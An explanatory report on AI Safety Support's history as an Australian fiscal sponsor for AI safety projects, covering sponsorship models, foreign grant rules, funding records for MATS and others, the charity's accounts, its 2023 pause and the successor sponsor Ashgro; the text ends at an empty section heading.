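# AI Safety Support as a fiscal sponsor of AI safety projects and researchers

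## What AI Safety Support was and how fiscal sponsorship works

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small organisation that helped people enter AI safety research, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn founded it in 2020. AISS ran its own services and also became a fiscal sponsor, meaning that its Australian charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, received and administered grants for projects and researchers who had no charity of their own, including the training programme MATS. Hepburn announced an indefinite pause of AISS's own services in July 2023, but the charity continued to host other people's projects.

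### The organisation and its services

AISS began in May 2020 as an initiative with a web page. Linsefors and Hepburn, who had both organised events such as AI Safety Camps, thought that many people wanted to work on AI safety but had no colleagues or institution to help them. They focused on early-career researchers and people moving in from other fields. Most were students with little or no income, so the founders relied on donations rather than fees.

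The longest-running service was the AI Safety Discussion Day, an online event with a talk on unfinished research, an icebreaker and small-group discussion. The founders ran it regularly from June 2020, and by November they were holding it twice a month, at different hours to suit different time zones. They also took calls from newcomers, kept a calendar of other groups' events, and helped grow the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace that Andrei Alexandru had created. A mentoring scheme matched volunteers with people who wanted advice. The field was so young that a third-year PhD student or an independent researcher with a few publications qualified as a mentor.

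*AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists later activities: a 2021 post on the results of a careers survey, an offer of free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety, and the launch of the site aisafety.training in January 2023. Some of this work continued after the pause. Linsefors's *Lots of Links*, an index of the field's courses, research agendas and funders, was last updated in December 2024.

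By the middle of 2020, both founders were spending most of their working time on AISS and needed salaries. Two donors, one in Canada and one in the United States, had pledged money on condition that their gifts were tax-deductible, but they could not deduct gifts to a new Australian initiative. So AISS advertised for a fiscal sponsor as well as for funding. By November 2020 it had an arrangement with Rethink Charity, which could accept gifts meant for AISS and make them deductible in both countries. Rethink Charity could also take money from US donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants.

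The first large grant on record followed this route. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) recommended $200,000 from the donor Jaan Tallinn for AISS and named Rethink Charity as the receiving charity, the legal body that the funder pays. AISS was therefore a sponsored project itself before it began sponsoring others. Other projects on the same list had similar arrangements. Money for the forecasting group AI Impacts went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and money for the web forum LessWrong went to the Center for Applied Rationality.

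AISS became its own legal entity in October 2020, when its founders made it an incorporated association, a structure that Australian law offers to clubs and small non-profits. It appears to be the "AISS Inc" in *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), a list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds individuals and small projects. The grant was $25,000 for six months of Hepburn's salary. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, described the future of AISS as unclear and wanted Hepburn to have support whatever happened to the organisation.

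The company, AI Safety Support Ltd, is a separate legal entity, and its starting date is harder to establish. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), an entry in a database that republishes Australian charity records, places the company in New South Wales and lists accounts from 2021 onwards, but doesn't include the date it was incorporated or registered as a charity. The entry gives 2020 as the founding year, but that fits the initiative and is not reliable evidence of when the company was formed. The 2021 accounts suggest that the company was a registered charity by the end of that reporting year.

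### What a fiscal sponsor does

Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) defines fiscal sponsorship as a legal arrangement in which a project without tax-exempt status operates under a charity that has it. In the US, this is called 501(c)(3) status, after the section of the tax code. According to Convergence Analysis, a US charity that hosts several outside teams working on AI risk, the sponsor receives and holds the funds, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns, and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose.

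A fiscal sponsorship starts with a written agreement. The Bush Foundation, a US grantmaker, requires in its rules for applicants (*Fiscal sponsorship information*) that the agreement confirm that the project furthers the sponsor's charitable purposes, preferably by a decision of the sponsor's board. The agreement must also include terms for ending the arrangement and state that the sponsor keeps complete control over the money and has no legal duty to spend it on the project.

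That last requirement can alarm a researcher who has just raised the money, but it exists because the donor's tax deduction depends on a real gift to a charity. If the charity had to hand the money straight to a private person, the tax authority could treat the charity as a conduit and refuse the deduction. The money therefore legally belongs to the sponsor, and the project lead can expect to direct it.

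The funder therefore deals with the sponsor. At the Bush Foundation, the sponsor signs the grant agreement, is responsible for meeting its terms and is listed as the grantee on the foundation's website. The project lead may well write the progress report, but if the report never arrives, the funder will raise it with the sponsor.

The form of sponsorship determines who employs the researcher and who pays if something goes wrong. US lawyers call the two common forms Model A and Model C. In Model A, the project has no legal existence apart from the sponsor, and all its assets and liabilities are the sponsor's, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor*. Superbloom is a non-profit that hosts projects in this way. Under the terms in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), project leaders and staff become Superbloom's employees, and Superbloom bears full legal liability for what the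 project does. It also owns any intellectual property the project creates, unless a written agreement says otherwise.

In Model C, the sponsor approves a project in advance, collects money for it and grants that money to a separate recipient, who may be an individual or an organisation. The recipient runs the work and meets its own tax and filing obligations. Allied Media Projects (2023), which sponsors projects this way, tells recipients that they keep legal and fiduciary responsibility and must manage their own tax reporting and liability.

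Suppose a hosted researcher organises a workshop and a guest is injured. Under Model A, the charity is legally the organiser, so the guest would claim against the charity. Under Model C, the recipient is the organiser, so the guest would claim first against the recipient. The charity would still have to account to the funder for the grant.

Sponsors have good reason to be selective under Model A, because a serious lawsuit over one project could drain the money they hold for all the others. Nonprofit Law Blog advises a Model A sponsor to examine a new project much as it would examine an organisation about to merge into it. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* says the charity considers a project's charitable purpose and how it fits the charity's mission, the source and structure of the funding, and the charity's own capacity to host the project. The charity promises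 a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call.

Sponsors usually charge a percentage of a project's income, commonly 6 to 10%. After AISS, Hepburn worked on Ashgro, a US sponsor for AI safety projects, which quotes a typical range of 5 to 10%, depending on a project's size, number of employees and complexity. Superbloom bills projects directly for needs beyond its standard services. In return for the fee, a project gets bookkeeping, payroll and tax-exempt status within weeks, whereas founding a charity can take many months.

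Losing autonomy can matter more to a project than the sponsor's fee. The sponsor is responsible for everything its projects do, so it will have rules on spending, hiring and travel, and it may be slow to approve exceptions. A project that wants to become independent has to negotiate its exit. A US group that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can avoid sponsorship fees by applying for its own charity status on a short form. This option is of little use to a researcher in Australia or Europe with a funding offer from a US foundation, who may need a sponsor abroad instead.

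### Paying a charity in another country

US law regulates private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or family, more tightly than public charities, which have many donors. Section 4945 of the tax code puts an excise tax on foundations' "taxable expenditures". According to the IRS guidance *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a foundation's grant to an organisation is subject to this tax unless the recipient is a public charity or an exempt operating foundation (a special class of foundation that runs its own programmes), or the foundation takes on a set of supervisory duties.

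Granting to a US public charity is simple for a foundation because the IRS has already recognised the charity's status. Few foreign charities have that recognition, and Australian registration only shows that a charity meets Australian tests, which differ from the US ones. A foreign charity can seek US recognition itself, which the IRS lists as a common situation in foreign grantmaking. Otherwise, the foundation normally chooses between an equivalency determination and expenditure responsibility.

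An equivalency determination is a good-faith finding, made before the grant, that the foreign organisation is equivalent to a US public charity. The final US regulations (Federal Register, 2015) confirmed that a foundation that makes this finding need not exercise expenditure responsibility. They also raised the standard of evidence. Rules proposed in 2012 would have accepted either a sworn statement from the grantee or written advice from a qualified tax practitioner, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Final Regulations Provide Guidance for Private Foundations Making Foreign Grants*. Under the final rules, the grantee's statement alone is no longer enough, so in practice a foundation pays for professional advice or relies on advice that already exists.

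That advice must meet further standards. *IRS Provides New Guidance to Simplify International Grantmaking by Private Foundations*, a note by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney on a 2017 IRS procedure, describes an opinion that the organisation would likely qualify on the date of writing. The financial information that goes with the opinion depends on the organisation's type and age. Someone must also check that the US government has not designated it a terrorist organisation.

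Under expenditure responsibility, the foundation's work comes after it makes the grant. According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, the foundation must make all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only for the stated purpose, obtain full reports from the grantee, and report in detail to the IRS. The Council on Foundations, an association of US grantmakers, adds in *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* that the grantee must keep the grant in a separate account. Reporting continues until the grantee has spent all the money, which can take several years.

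Advisers disagree about whether expenditure responsibility or an equivalency determination is more burdensome. Farella Braun + Martel call expenditure responsibility costly and time-consuming, but the Council on Foundations says grantmakers often prefer it because an equivalency determination requires so much information upfront. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the grant. If a foundation is making a single grant to an organization it will never fund again, expenditure responsibility may well be less work. An equivalency determination may make more sense for a foreign charity that receives US grants for one project after another, since it concerns the charity itself and the same evidence can support each new grant while it remains current.

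This makes a foreign charity with an equivalency determination attractive as a fiscal sponsor. The Sydney AI Safety Space, a co-working hub, now uses this arrangement. Its fundraising page lists Good Ancestors Ltd as its fiscal sponsor and describes it as a non-US charity with equivalence to a 501(c)(3). However, an individual US taxpayer generally cannot deduct a gift made directly to a foreign charity, even if a foundation has made an equivalency determination. For the American who made a conditional pledge to AISS in 2020, giving through a US body such as Rethink Charity was still the straightforward option.

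### One grant from funder to researcher

By 2023 AISS's charity was itself acting as a fiscal sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $269,000 for the general support of Holtman Systems Research and names the receiving charity as "AI Safety Support Ltd - Equivalency Determination".

To produce the figure, six recommenders each stated how valuable they thought additional dollars would be for each applicant. An algorithm then allotted money according to each recommender's priorities in turn. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their inputs, and the two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, could make final adjustments. The figure is a recommendation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some grants might not happen if they prove difficult or slow to finalise, so the entry does not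 prove that anyone paid. It also does not show which funder was to pay or through what legal vehicle.

If the grant went ahead as listed, the funder sent $269,000 to AI Safety Support Ltd in Australia. If the funder was a US private foundation, the equivalency determination would have meant it didn't need to exercise expenditure responsibility. The charity then owned the money, held it for the purpose the funder had named, and had to give the funder any reports the grant agreement required.

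The sponsor then took its fee, if it charged one. A 5% fee would have been $13,450, leaving $255,550 for the research, and a 10% fee would have been $26,900, leaving $242,100. What AI Safety Support Ltd charged, if anything, is unknown, so these illustrative rates come from the range that Ashgro quotes.

The last step depends on the form of the agreement. Under Model A, the charity would have employed the researcher and paid the project's bills itself. Under Model C, it would have granted the balance to Holtman Systems Research, which would have been responsible for its own taxes and liabilities. The grantee had its own organisational name, which fits Model C somewhat better, but many Model A projects have names too.

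### The terms AISS offered

Only a second-hand outline of AISS's own hosting terms survives, in CivicGraph's (2026) summary of the AISS website, based on an automated scan in May 2026. According to the summary, AISS offers fiscal sponsorship to people who want to run projects without setting up a legal entity. There is no formal application, and people interested are asked to write to the founders and explain what they need. The summary does not give a fee, specify whether the project became part of the charity or received a re-grant, or mention employment or liability.

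The founders' posts add little detail. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn (2023) says only that the charity supported several other projects and would continue to do so. In the replies, one commenter said they had used the fiscal sponsorship as well as the health coaching, newsletter and Slack. Another regretted the loss of a plan, discussed with AISS, for an organisation that could sponsor UK work visas. AISS evidently could not yet do this.

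CivicGraph also reports a motto from the website, "helping instead of vetting", meaning that people should not have to prove their worth before AISS would help them. This principle is easy to follow for a careers call or a discussion group, but a charity that holds other people's grants must make sure that each project is charitable and that the money goes where the funder intended. Hepburn and Linsefors may have meant the motto only for the support services. Neither the summary nor the 2023 post explains how they screened the projects they hosted or who had the final say.

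## What the funders' grant records show

Most of the grant money recorded under AISS's name was for other people's projects. The known grants to run AISS itself total $425,000. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the records, recommended more than $7.4 million to AISS for other projects, and almost nine-tenths of that was for MATS. However, another charity was MATS's fiscal sponsor, and AISS's main job appears to have been paying stipends to MATS participants.

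### Grants for AISS and grants for other projects

Three grants supported AISS's own work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for general support in 2021. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, granted another $200,000. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $25,000 in 2021 for Hepburn's salary, which is a borderline case because it supported Hepburn personally.

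Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommends grants mainly on behalf of the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It publishes its recommendations in an online database, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, publishes many of the same entries. A typical entry, such as Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Technical Program*, consists of the recipient's name, the month of the award, the amount and a few sentences on the purpose.

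Open Philanthropy recommended every grant in the table below. The only known grant through AISS from another funder is one the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Holtman Systems Research in 2023.

| Date | Project | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Jaime Sevilla's research group on trends in machine learning | $42,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | MATS, third cohort | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
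| April 2023 | Owain Evans's research on situational awareness | $408,971, shared with two other charities | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | ARENA, a training programme in machine learning | $146,165 | Good Ventures |
| June 2023 | MATS, fourth cohort | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
| By July 2024 | Participants in the Astra Fellowship | $617,000 | Open Philanthropy |
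| May 2024 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | MATS extension | $709,567 | Good Ventures |

The five MATS entries add up to $6,602,647. Open Philanthropy awarded $3,823,807 of this, or 58%, after Hepburn announced the pause of AISS's own services in July 2023. Grants for ARENA, the Astra Fellowship and Sevilla's group add $805,165, bringing the total that went to AISS alone to $7,407,812. AISS's share of the money for Evans's research is unknown.

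Open Philanthropy sometimes revises an entry after the award. It updated the Astra amount in July 2024 and the amount for Evans's research in September 2025. The MATS amounts seem unchanged. In May 2026, Longterm Wiki, a site that republishes grant data, still listed $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort. In 2025, Open Philanthropy still listed $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 programme, and its figure for the May 2024 award matches the one on Good Ventures' site. The entries for November 2022 and October 2024 have no note of a revision.

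### How AISS, SERI and BERI divided the work on MATS

MATS, originally the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme, matches new researchers with experienced mentors. Participants, called scholars, spend about ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley, California, working on a research project and attending seminars and workshops. The programme began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI).

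Open Philanthropy first supported MATS through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that helps university research groups with administration. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 to BERI in April 2022 for the second cohort. AISS became a recipient that November, when Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to support AISS's "collaboration" with SERI on the third cohort. For the fourth cohort, in June 2023, it again funded a collaboration between AISS and SERI and made a separate grant to BERI.

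By November 2023, SERI no longer appeared in the grant descriptions. The $732,631 for AISS was to support its collaboration with BERI. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,641,368 to BERI for the same collaboration, apparently in the same round. Conjecture, an AI safety company, received MATS funding too. Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 to it for office space and operations support when one cohort continued its work in London.

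"Collaboration" could mean fiscal sponsorship or almost any other working arrangement, but MATS's *Financial Transparency* identifies BERI as MATS's fiscal sponsor before 2024. Other funders also treated BERI as the sponsor. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named BERI as the receiving charity for $885,000 to MATS's main programme and $282,300 to MATS London Ltd, both for general support. On the funding platform Manifund, a donor asked how to support MATS from a donor-advised fund and later reported that they could send the money to BERI and mention MATS.

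AISS paid the scholars. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS "itself cannot provide any funding", but AISS has offered a $14,400 stipend for completing the programme. MATS provides travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. The full stipend is for 12 weeks of full-time work, or $1,200 a week, and scholars who do less receive proportionally less. AISS's stipend for the ten-week programme in winter 2024–25 was $12,000, the same weekly rate.

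MATS tells scholars to treat their stipends as private grants to individuals from "AI Safety Support, not MATS", and warns that they may owe tax on them in the country where they live. This resembles Model C sponsorship, with each scholar as a recipient. If the comparison is right, AISS was supporting individual scholars, and the programme they attended had a different sponsor.

Before AISS, the Long-Term Future Fund paid MATS scholars, offering an earlier cohort $6,000 for completing the initial training and $16,000 for the main programme. SERI had told that cohort's applicants, too, that it could not fund them itself.

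The grant amounts for winter 2023–24 fit this division of work. AISS's $732,631 comes to about $12,200 per scholar for 60 scholars, the number MATS reported on Manifund for a recent cohort. That is close to the stipend AISS paid a year later. BERI received more than three times as much, which would make sense if it was covering staff, housing and offices.

The May 2024 award fits less well. It was enough for about 198 stipends of $12,000, or 99 in each of the two cohorts it covered. Either the programme had grown a great deal or AISS was paying for more than the basic stipend.

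MATS does not explain why an Australian charity paid the scholars when a US charity, BERI, already sponsored the programme. One possible reason is that many of the scholars were not American. MATS told applicants from abroad that they could come on short-term visitor visas, and grants from a separate charity may have been simpler to arrange than payments from BERI. This is a guess, and the choice may have depended more on which organisation had staff free to handle the payments.

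### How MATS became a direct grantee

MATS now has its own US 501(c)(3) public charity, MATS Research Inc. MATS publishes the charity's 2023 Form 990-N, a short annual notice that small charities file, so the charity existed before the sponsorship ended. BERI sent it $1,000 on 29 January 2024, a further $1,499,000 in three payments by early June, and another $450,000 in March 2025. MATS lists these payments as donations, but they look like a sponsor transferring the balance it held for a departing project.

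Open Philanthropy's first recorded grant to the new charity came in June 2024, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists it at $3,382,029. A month earlier, AISS had received a grant for the same cohorts, listed in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The two entries have almost the same wording, so a reader could easily take them for one grant whose recipient had changed.

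Open Philanthropy's awards to AISS and to the new charity, MATS Research, are separate. The amounts differ by about $1 million, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy's database still listed both awards, the second under the title *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. MATS's receipts confirm the June award to the dollar. MATS received $3,000,000 on 11 June 2024 and $382,029 on 15 November. It received another $660,000 on 30 December.

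AISS is not on MATS's lists of cash donors for 2024 and 2025. If AISS had been holding money for MATS and passing it on, it would probably be listed, as BERI is. Its absence is further evidence that AISS paid scholars directly.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund AISS after MATS became independent. In October 2024, four months after the first direct grant, it recommended a $709,567 grant from Good Ventures, titled *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. The grant was meant to let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research. Split equally among ten people, it would have been about $71,000 each, so it probably covered more than ordinary stipends. This is the last known grant to AISS for MATS.

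The next large award went to MATS itself. According to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, Open Philanthropy recommended in May 2025 that MATS receive $23,648,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, but MATS's receipts support the figure. MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025, $20 less than half the total.

It is unclear whether AISS still pays the stipends. MATS named AISS as the payer in its guidance for the winter 2026 programme, more than a year after AISS's last known MATS grant. But the same guidance includes dates and instructions for summer 2025, so the stipend passage may also be out of date.

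### The smaller projects

The $42,000 for Jaime Sevilla's group was to expand its research on trends in machine learning. Sevilla went on to co-found Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power, data and money used to build AI systems. Sevilla's group is the clearest case of a small team that received money through AISS and later became an established organisation.

Owain Evans's project tested language models for situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Open Philanthropy first reported the funding as $443,716, in three grants to AISS, BERI and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* lists the current figure, $408,971. The money was for salaries, office space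 and computing.

Evans and several co-authors published *Taken out of context*, a paper on measuring situational awareness, in September 2023. MATS lists it on Manifund among papers featuring its scholars' research, so Evans's project and the training programme overlapped. Evans later founded Truthful AI, a Berkeley research group that continues this line of work.

The other two grants also supported training. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning skills to people interested in AI safety. Good Ventures describes AISS's $146,165 grant as one of two for the programme; the other went to Conjecture. The Astra Fellowship pairs independent researchers with experienced advisers for projects lasting two to three months. Open Philanthropy said its $617,000 grant was to support "individuals participating" in the fellowship, so AISS may have paid stipends there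 too.

### What grant records cannot show

None of these entries includes the contract between AISS and a project, so they don't show who employed the researchers or who was liable for their work. They also don't show what fee, if any, AISS charged. A 5% fee on the MATS grants would have brought in about $330,000, more than any single grant AISS received for its own work.

Adding up the entries by recipient can also give misleading totals. Good Ventures lists the whole $408,971 for Evans's research under AISS, although two other charities shared it, and does not give each charity's share. Open Philanthropy likewise combined three grants into one figure for each of the third and fourth MATS cohorts, without explaining what each grant was for.

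As with the Holtman grant, a recommendation does not prove payment, and the payer may not be the body that recommended the grant. MATS received some of its Coefficient Giving money through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and some through the National Philanthropic Trust, both US charities that manage donor-advised funds. It received other money directly from Good Ventures. AISS has no comparable public list of receipts, so it is uncertain which of these bodies paid AISS, or whether any relied on AISS's equivalency determination.

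Individual researchers are the hardest recipients to trace. In its second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the receiving charity as "TBD" for dozens of awards from Lightspeed Grants, a related programme. Many of those awards were for research by individuals, and any of several charities could have received the money.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund paid over 16 months. Its entries usually give a name, an amount and a purpose, with no separate field for a receiving charity. Even the $316,000 grant for MATS in June 2022 has no named payee. The total also includes $1.41 million for 52 grantees who asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. A researcher whom AISS hosted could therefore appear in the report without any mention of AISS, or not appear at all.

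## What the charity's accounts and the people involved show

AI Safety Support Ltd's accounts cover all its income, including any grants that funders' lists leave out. The charity took in $5.7 million in 2023, granted $4.7 million to others and finished the year with $27,000 in net assets. Most of its money was for other people's projects, so AISS could run out of funds for its own services while the charity was paying out millions. By then, Hepburn was also running Ashgro, a US fiscal sponsor that later hosted AISS itself.

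### Three years of accounts

CivicGraph (2026) has figures for 2021 to 2023 from the annual statements that AI Safety Support Ltd filed with Australia's charity regulator.

| Year | Income | Spending | Grants made | Surplus | Total assets | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $154,000 | $154,000 | Not listed | $0 | $350,000 | Not listed |
| 2022 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $2.1 million | −$337 | $1.3 million | −$3,455 |
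| 2023 | $5.7 million | $5.6 million | $4.7 million | $30,000 | $1.2 million | $27,000 |

CivicGraph does not give the currency, but an Australian charity's accounts are almost certainly in Australian dollars. The Australian dollar was worth about 70 US cents in 2022 and 66 in 2023, so the charity's 2023 income was roughly US$3.8 million.

The dates of the charity's financial year are also missing. The grant records fit a calendar year much better than a year ending on 30 June, which many Australian organisations use. Open Philanthropy recommended the first large MATS grant, of US$1,538,000, in November 2022. If the 2022 accounts had closed that June, almost nothing on record would explain an income of $3.0 million.

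In 2023 the charity granted $4.6 million abroad and only $131,000 in Australia. This fits the evidence that it paid stipends directly to MATS scholars, who mostly worked in California.

The charity also spent roughly $900,000 a year on things other than grants in 2022 and 2023. CivicGraph lists ten volunteers and the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff, whose salaries would probably account for less than half of that sum. The rest may have gone on AISS's own services and on bills that the charity paid for its projects. The charity could therefore have granted money to some projects, as in Model C, while running others internally, as in Model A.

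### Why income and spending nearly match

AI Safety Support Ltd came within $337 of breaking even in 2022 and within about $30,000 in 2023. A charity that raises money one year and spends it the next would normally show a surplus followed by a deficit. The most likely reason AI Safety Support didn't is the way it recorded grants. Under Australian accounting rules, a charity that receives money with specific, enforceable obligations can first record it as a liability, because it still owes the work, and then count it as income as it meets those obligations.

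Suppose a funder sends $1 million in December for stipends that the charity will pay in March. At the end of December, the charity has an extra $1 million in the bank and an extra $1 million in liabilities, but no extra income. In March it pays the stipends and records $1 million of both income and spending, so the grant adds nothing to the surplus in either year.

The balance sheet fits this explanation. At the end of 2023 the charity had $1.2 million in assets, but only $27,000 after subtracting its liabilities. Most of the difference was probably unspent project money. The charity recorded $896 of the year's income as donations, so it must have put its large grants under another heading.

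Ashgro does similar work, but its accounts look very different. Intellispect's *Ashgro Inc*, which reproduces parts of Ashgro's US tax return for 2023, lists income of $2,104,518, spending of $527,410 and net assets of $1,637,653. Ashgro evidently counted grants as income when it received them. Most of its balance was presumably for its projects too, although the return classifies all of it as free of donor restrictions.

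The accounts of AI Safety Support Ltd won't exactly match the funders' lists. Funders list a grant by the date they awarded it, usually in US dollars. The charity may record the same money as income a year later, converted at a different exchange rate.

As a rough comparison, the charity's income over the three years was about US$6 million, while known grants to AISS for other projects up to the end of 2023 total at most US$5 million. That maximum applies only if AISS received all the money for Evans's research, the Holtman grant went ahead, and the undated grants for Astra and Sevilla's group fell within the period. AISS's own grants could explain up to $425,000 of the gap, leaving more than half a million dollars unexplained. The true gap is probably wider, because the charity had not yet spent all the money from the latest grants. It therefore seems to have hosted some projects that are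 not in the public grant records.

### The pause of July 2023

Hepburn announced the indefinite pause on 30 July 2023, some time after the support services had stopped. The announcement left open the possibility that AISS would reopen, perhaps under someone else. Hepburn also wrote that the pause should not affect the projects the charity supported, and the support did continue for MATS, at least.

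In the announcement, Hepburn said a lack of funding was only part of the reason and asked people not to offer money. When readers asked for more detail, Hepburn confirmed that burnout was the other part. AISS had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and ran out of money while waiting for a decision. By then, even full funding would not have made Hepburn want to be in charge the next time AISS had to raise money.

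Another commenter believed the closure was entirely due to lack of money, but added that unpaid people tend to leave and that a project is hard to restart once they have gone. This is close to Hepburn's explanation, because a long wait without secure funding could easily have contributed to the burnout.

The wait also seems to have discouraged another potential funder. A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn spoke to someone who could have personally paid for a year of AISS's work. This person hesitated mainly because the LTFF hadn't made a decision. They assumed the LTFF had enough money, so they suspected it had concerns about AISS that they didn't know about.

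A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was short of money. The LTFF would already have rejected AISS's application if it had fallen below the fund's normal standard. Had Hepburn known this earlier, Hepburn could have told the donor, which might have helped both AISS and the LTFF raise money. Hepburn therefore asked funders above all for better communication, which would help applicants even if decisions took just as long.

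This is Hepburn's account of a private conversation, and the donor might have declined anyway. But there is separate evidence that the LTFF needed money. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed recommendations totalling $761,659 for the LTFF's general support, including money from Lightspeed Grants.

If the LTFF expected to raise more money, holding a good application may have seemed better than rejecting it, and the fund could hardly promise a date without knowing when the money would come. But it could easily have explained the delay to AISS.

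The LTFF is closing. EA Funds, which runs it, announced in 2026 that a new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of its work. The LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. EA Funds has given the new fund a full-time team and made quick, reliable replies one of its top priorities, because applicants who wait too long may have to take safer jobs instead. It has not yet committed to a response time.

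### Why hosted money could not save AISS

The charity had to spend hosted money on the purposes its funders had chosen. Using a MATS grant to pay for AISS's newsletter or careers calls would have broken the grant's terms. At the end of 2022, the charity had $1.3 million in assets, but its liabilities exceeded them by $3,455. It had no reserve to pay AISS's own staff during a long wait for a decision.

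AISS also had few funders of its own. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support* page lists three grants for its work by July 2022, and there is no known later grant for its support services. One of the three funders, the FTX Future Fund, closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

A 5% sponsorship fee on the charity's 2023 income would have raised about $285,000. But the charity would first have had to pay for the bookkeeping, payments and reports that hosting required, so there might have been little left for coaching or events. The published totals don't show whether it charged a fee, because a fee would only have moved money from a project's budget to the charity's overheads.

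### What users said

Hepburn's announcement drew 17 comments, including replies, and many of them offered thanks. Only one person said they had used the fiscal sponsorship, and they found it very helpful. Another commenter praised AISS for helping people without close connections to the field's inner circles, and listed fiscal sponsorship as one of the gaps it had filled.

The commenter who had hoped AISS would sponsor a UK work visa had discussed arranging this over the next one or two years. They wrote that losing this option might affect their decision to move to the UK. A reply, apparently from Hepburn, mentioned a continuing plan to set up a research organisation there.

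These comments are weak evidence of how well the sponsorship worked. People mostly write kind things when an organisation closes, and anyone with a bad experience may have kept quiet. None of the commenters described how fast AISS paid, what it charged or how it handled a disagreement, all of which a researcher would want to know before choosing a sponsor.

### Ashgro's terms and funders

Ashgro was already operating before Hepburn announced the pause. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* dates the charity's formation to 2022, and Holdings' *Ashgro Inc* dates its tax-exempt status to January 2023. Hepburn has been Ashgro's president since the charity's first filing. The tax returns list Hepburn as working 20 hours a week in 2023 and 40 in 2024, with no pay from Ashgro in either year.

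Unlike AISS, Ashgro publishes its main terms. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, it generally uses Model A, hires the project lead as an employee and typically charges 5 to 10% of the project's income. It can work with projects in most countries and gives project leads an online portal that shows how much money they have left. Under US charity law, the projects it hosts cannot support election candidates and can do only limited lobbying.

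Ashgro aims these terms at projects that are small or may be temporary, such as an independent researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety projects, also lists as alternatives BERI, Rethink Priorities and the Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects.

Ashgro probably did not employ everyone who worked on its projects. Its 2023 tax return lists nine programmes but only three employees, and Ashgro's largest expense was $174,882 for outside services. Some projects may have been too new to have hired anyone, and others may have relied on contractors.

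Ashgro was simpler to fund than AI Safety Support Ltd because it was a US public charity. A US foundation could pay it without an equivalency determination or expenditure responsibility, and US taxpayers could deduct gifts to it. These advantages matter because many of the field's funders are in the US. In an appeal on Manifund, the Australian group Good Ancestors said that funding was hard to find in Australia because of the country's charity laws, its lack of major philanthropy, and most international funders' focus on the US.

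Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* shows Ashgro's income growing from $75,031 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024. Grantable also traces $2.9 million of the income from 2023 and 2024 to seven organisations. More than half of that $2.9 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which both manage donor-advised funds. AI Safety Support Ltd's equivalency determination could have made some of the same funders willing to fund the charity, but they would have had to check that the determination was still current.

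Two of Ashgro's users also describe its service in testimonials on its home page, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. The coordinator of AI Safety Info credits Ashgro with helping to pay a global team and track the budget. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research group Timaeus, describes Hepburn and the team as responsive and knowledgeable about running a non-profit. These comments are more specific than the ones about AISS, but Ashgro chose which ones to display.

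### What moved from AISS to Ashgro

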